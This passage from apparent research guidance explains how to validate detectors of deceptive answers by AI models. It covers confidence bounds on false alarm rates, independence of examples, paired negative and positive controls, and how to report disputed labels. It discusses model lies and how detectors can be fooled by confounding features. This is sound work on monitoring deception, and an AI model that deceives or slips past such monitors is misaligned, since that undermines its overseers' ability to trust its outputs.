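An ordinary significance test would pass the study that provides almost no information and fail the one showing that the effect is small. The margin should depend on how the detector will be used, and the team has to set it before seeing the results so that it can't pick one that the detector already meets.

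The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If a detector's false positive rate were 1%, the chance of no flags in 300 independent honest examples would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if the detector flags none of the 300, we can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 1%. Each flag raises this upper limit quickly.

| Flags in 300 honest examples | Observed rate | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
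|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

With no flags, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of examples, so a team needs about 3,000 examples to show that the rate is below 0.1%. The examples must also be independent. If the 300 examples are 30 rewrites of each of ten scenarios, and the detector gives the same result for every rewrite of a scenario, the team effectively has ten examples, and finding no flags shows only that the rate is below 26%.

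### Pairing negative and positive controls

Each negative control needs a positive control that reverses it. If the negative control consists of honest answers in staged scenarios, the positive control should consist of lies in ordinary-looking ones. Lies in staged scenarios would be a poor choice, because a detector of staging would flag them too. The passing mark for the positive control should also be set in advance. For example, catching 285 of 300 lies shows with 95% confidence that the detector catches at least 92% of lies of that kind.

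| Honest, with the nuisance | Deceptive, without it | Likely reading | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Fires | The detector responds to this kind of lie, and this nuisance alone doesn't set it off | Do the lies share some other feature? |
| Quiet | Quiet | The detector is insensitive, so passing the negative control means little | Are the supposed lies really lies? |
| Fires | Fires | The detector responds to both | Does the honest set contain lies? |
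| Fires | Quiet | The detector responds to the nuisance and not to this kind of lie | Did deception and the nuisance always occur together in training? |

A result between "quiet" and "fires" belongs in none of these rows. If the detector flags five of the 300 honest examples and the team's limit was 2%, the observed rate of 1.7% is below the limit, but the true rate could be as high as 3.5%. The team needs more examples before it can call the detector quiet.

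The published report should give the result of every planned control, including any that failed. It should give the number of separate scenarios as well as responses. It should list instructed and uninstructed lies separately, since there are usually too few uninstructed lies to affect a pooled score. It should also say who or what assigned the labels and how often a second judge disagreed.

If the labels are disputed, the team can report the result under each labeling. Suppose six of the 300 honest examples are role-played falsehoods, and the detector's five flags are all on those six. If role-play counts as honest, the upper limit on the false positive rate is 3.5%. If it counts as lying, there are no false positives in the remaining 294 examples, and the upper limit is 1.0%.
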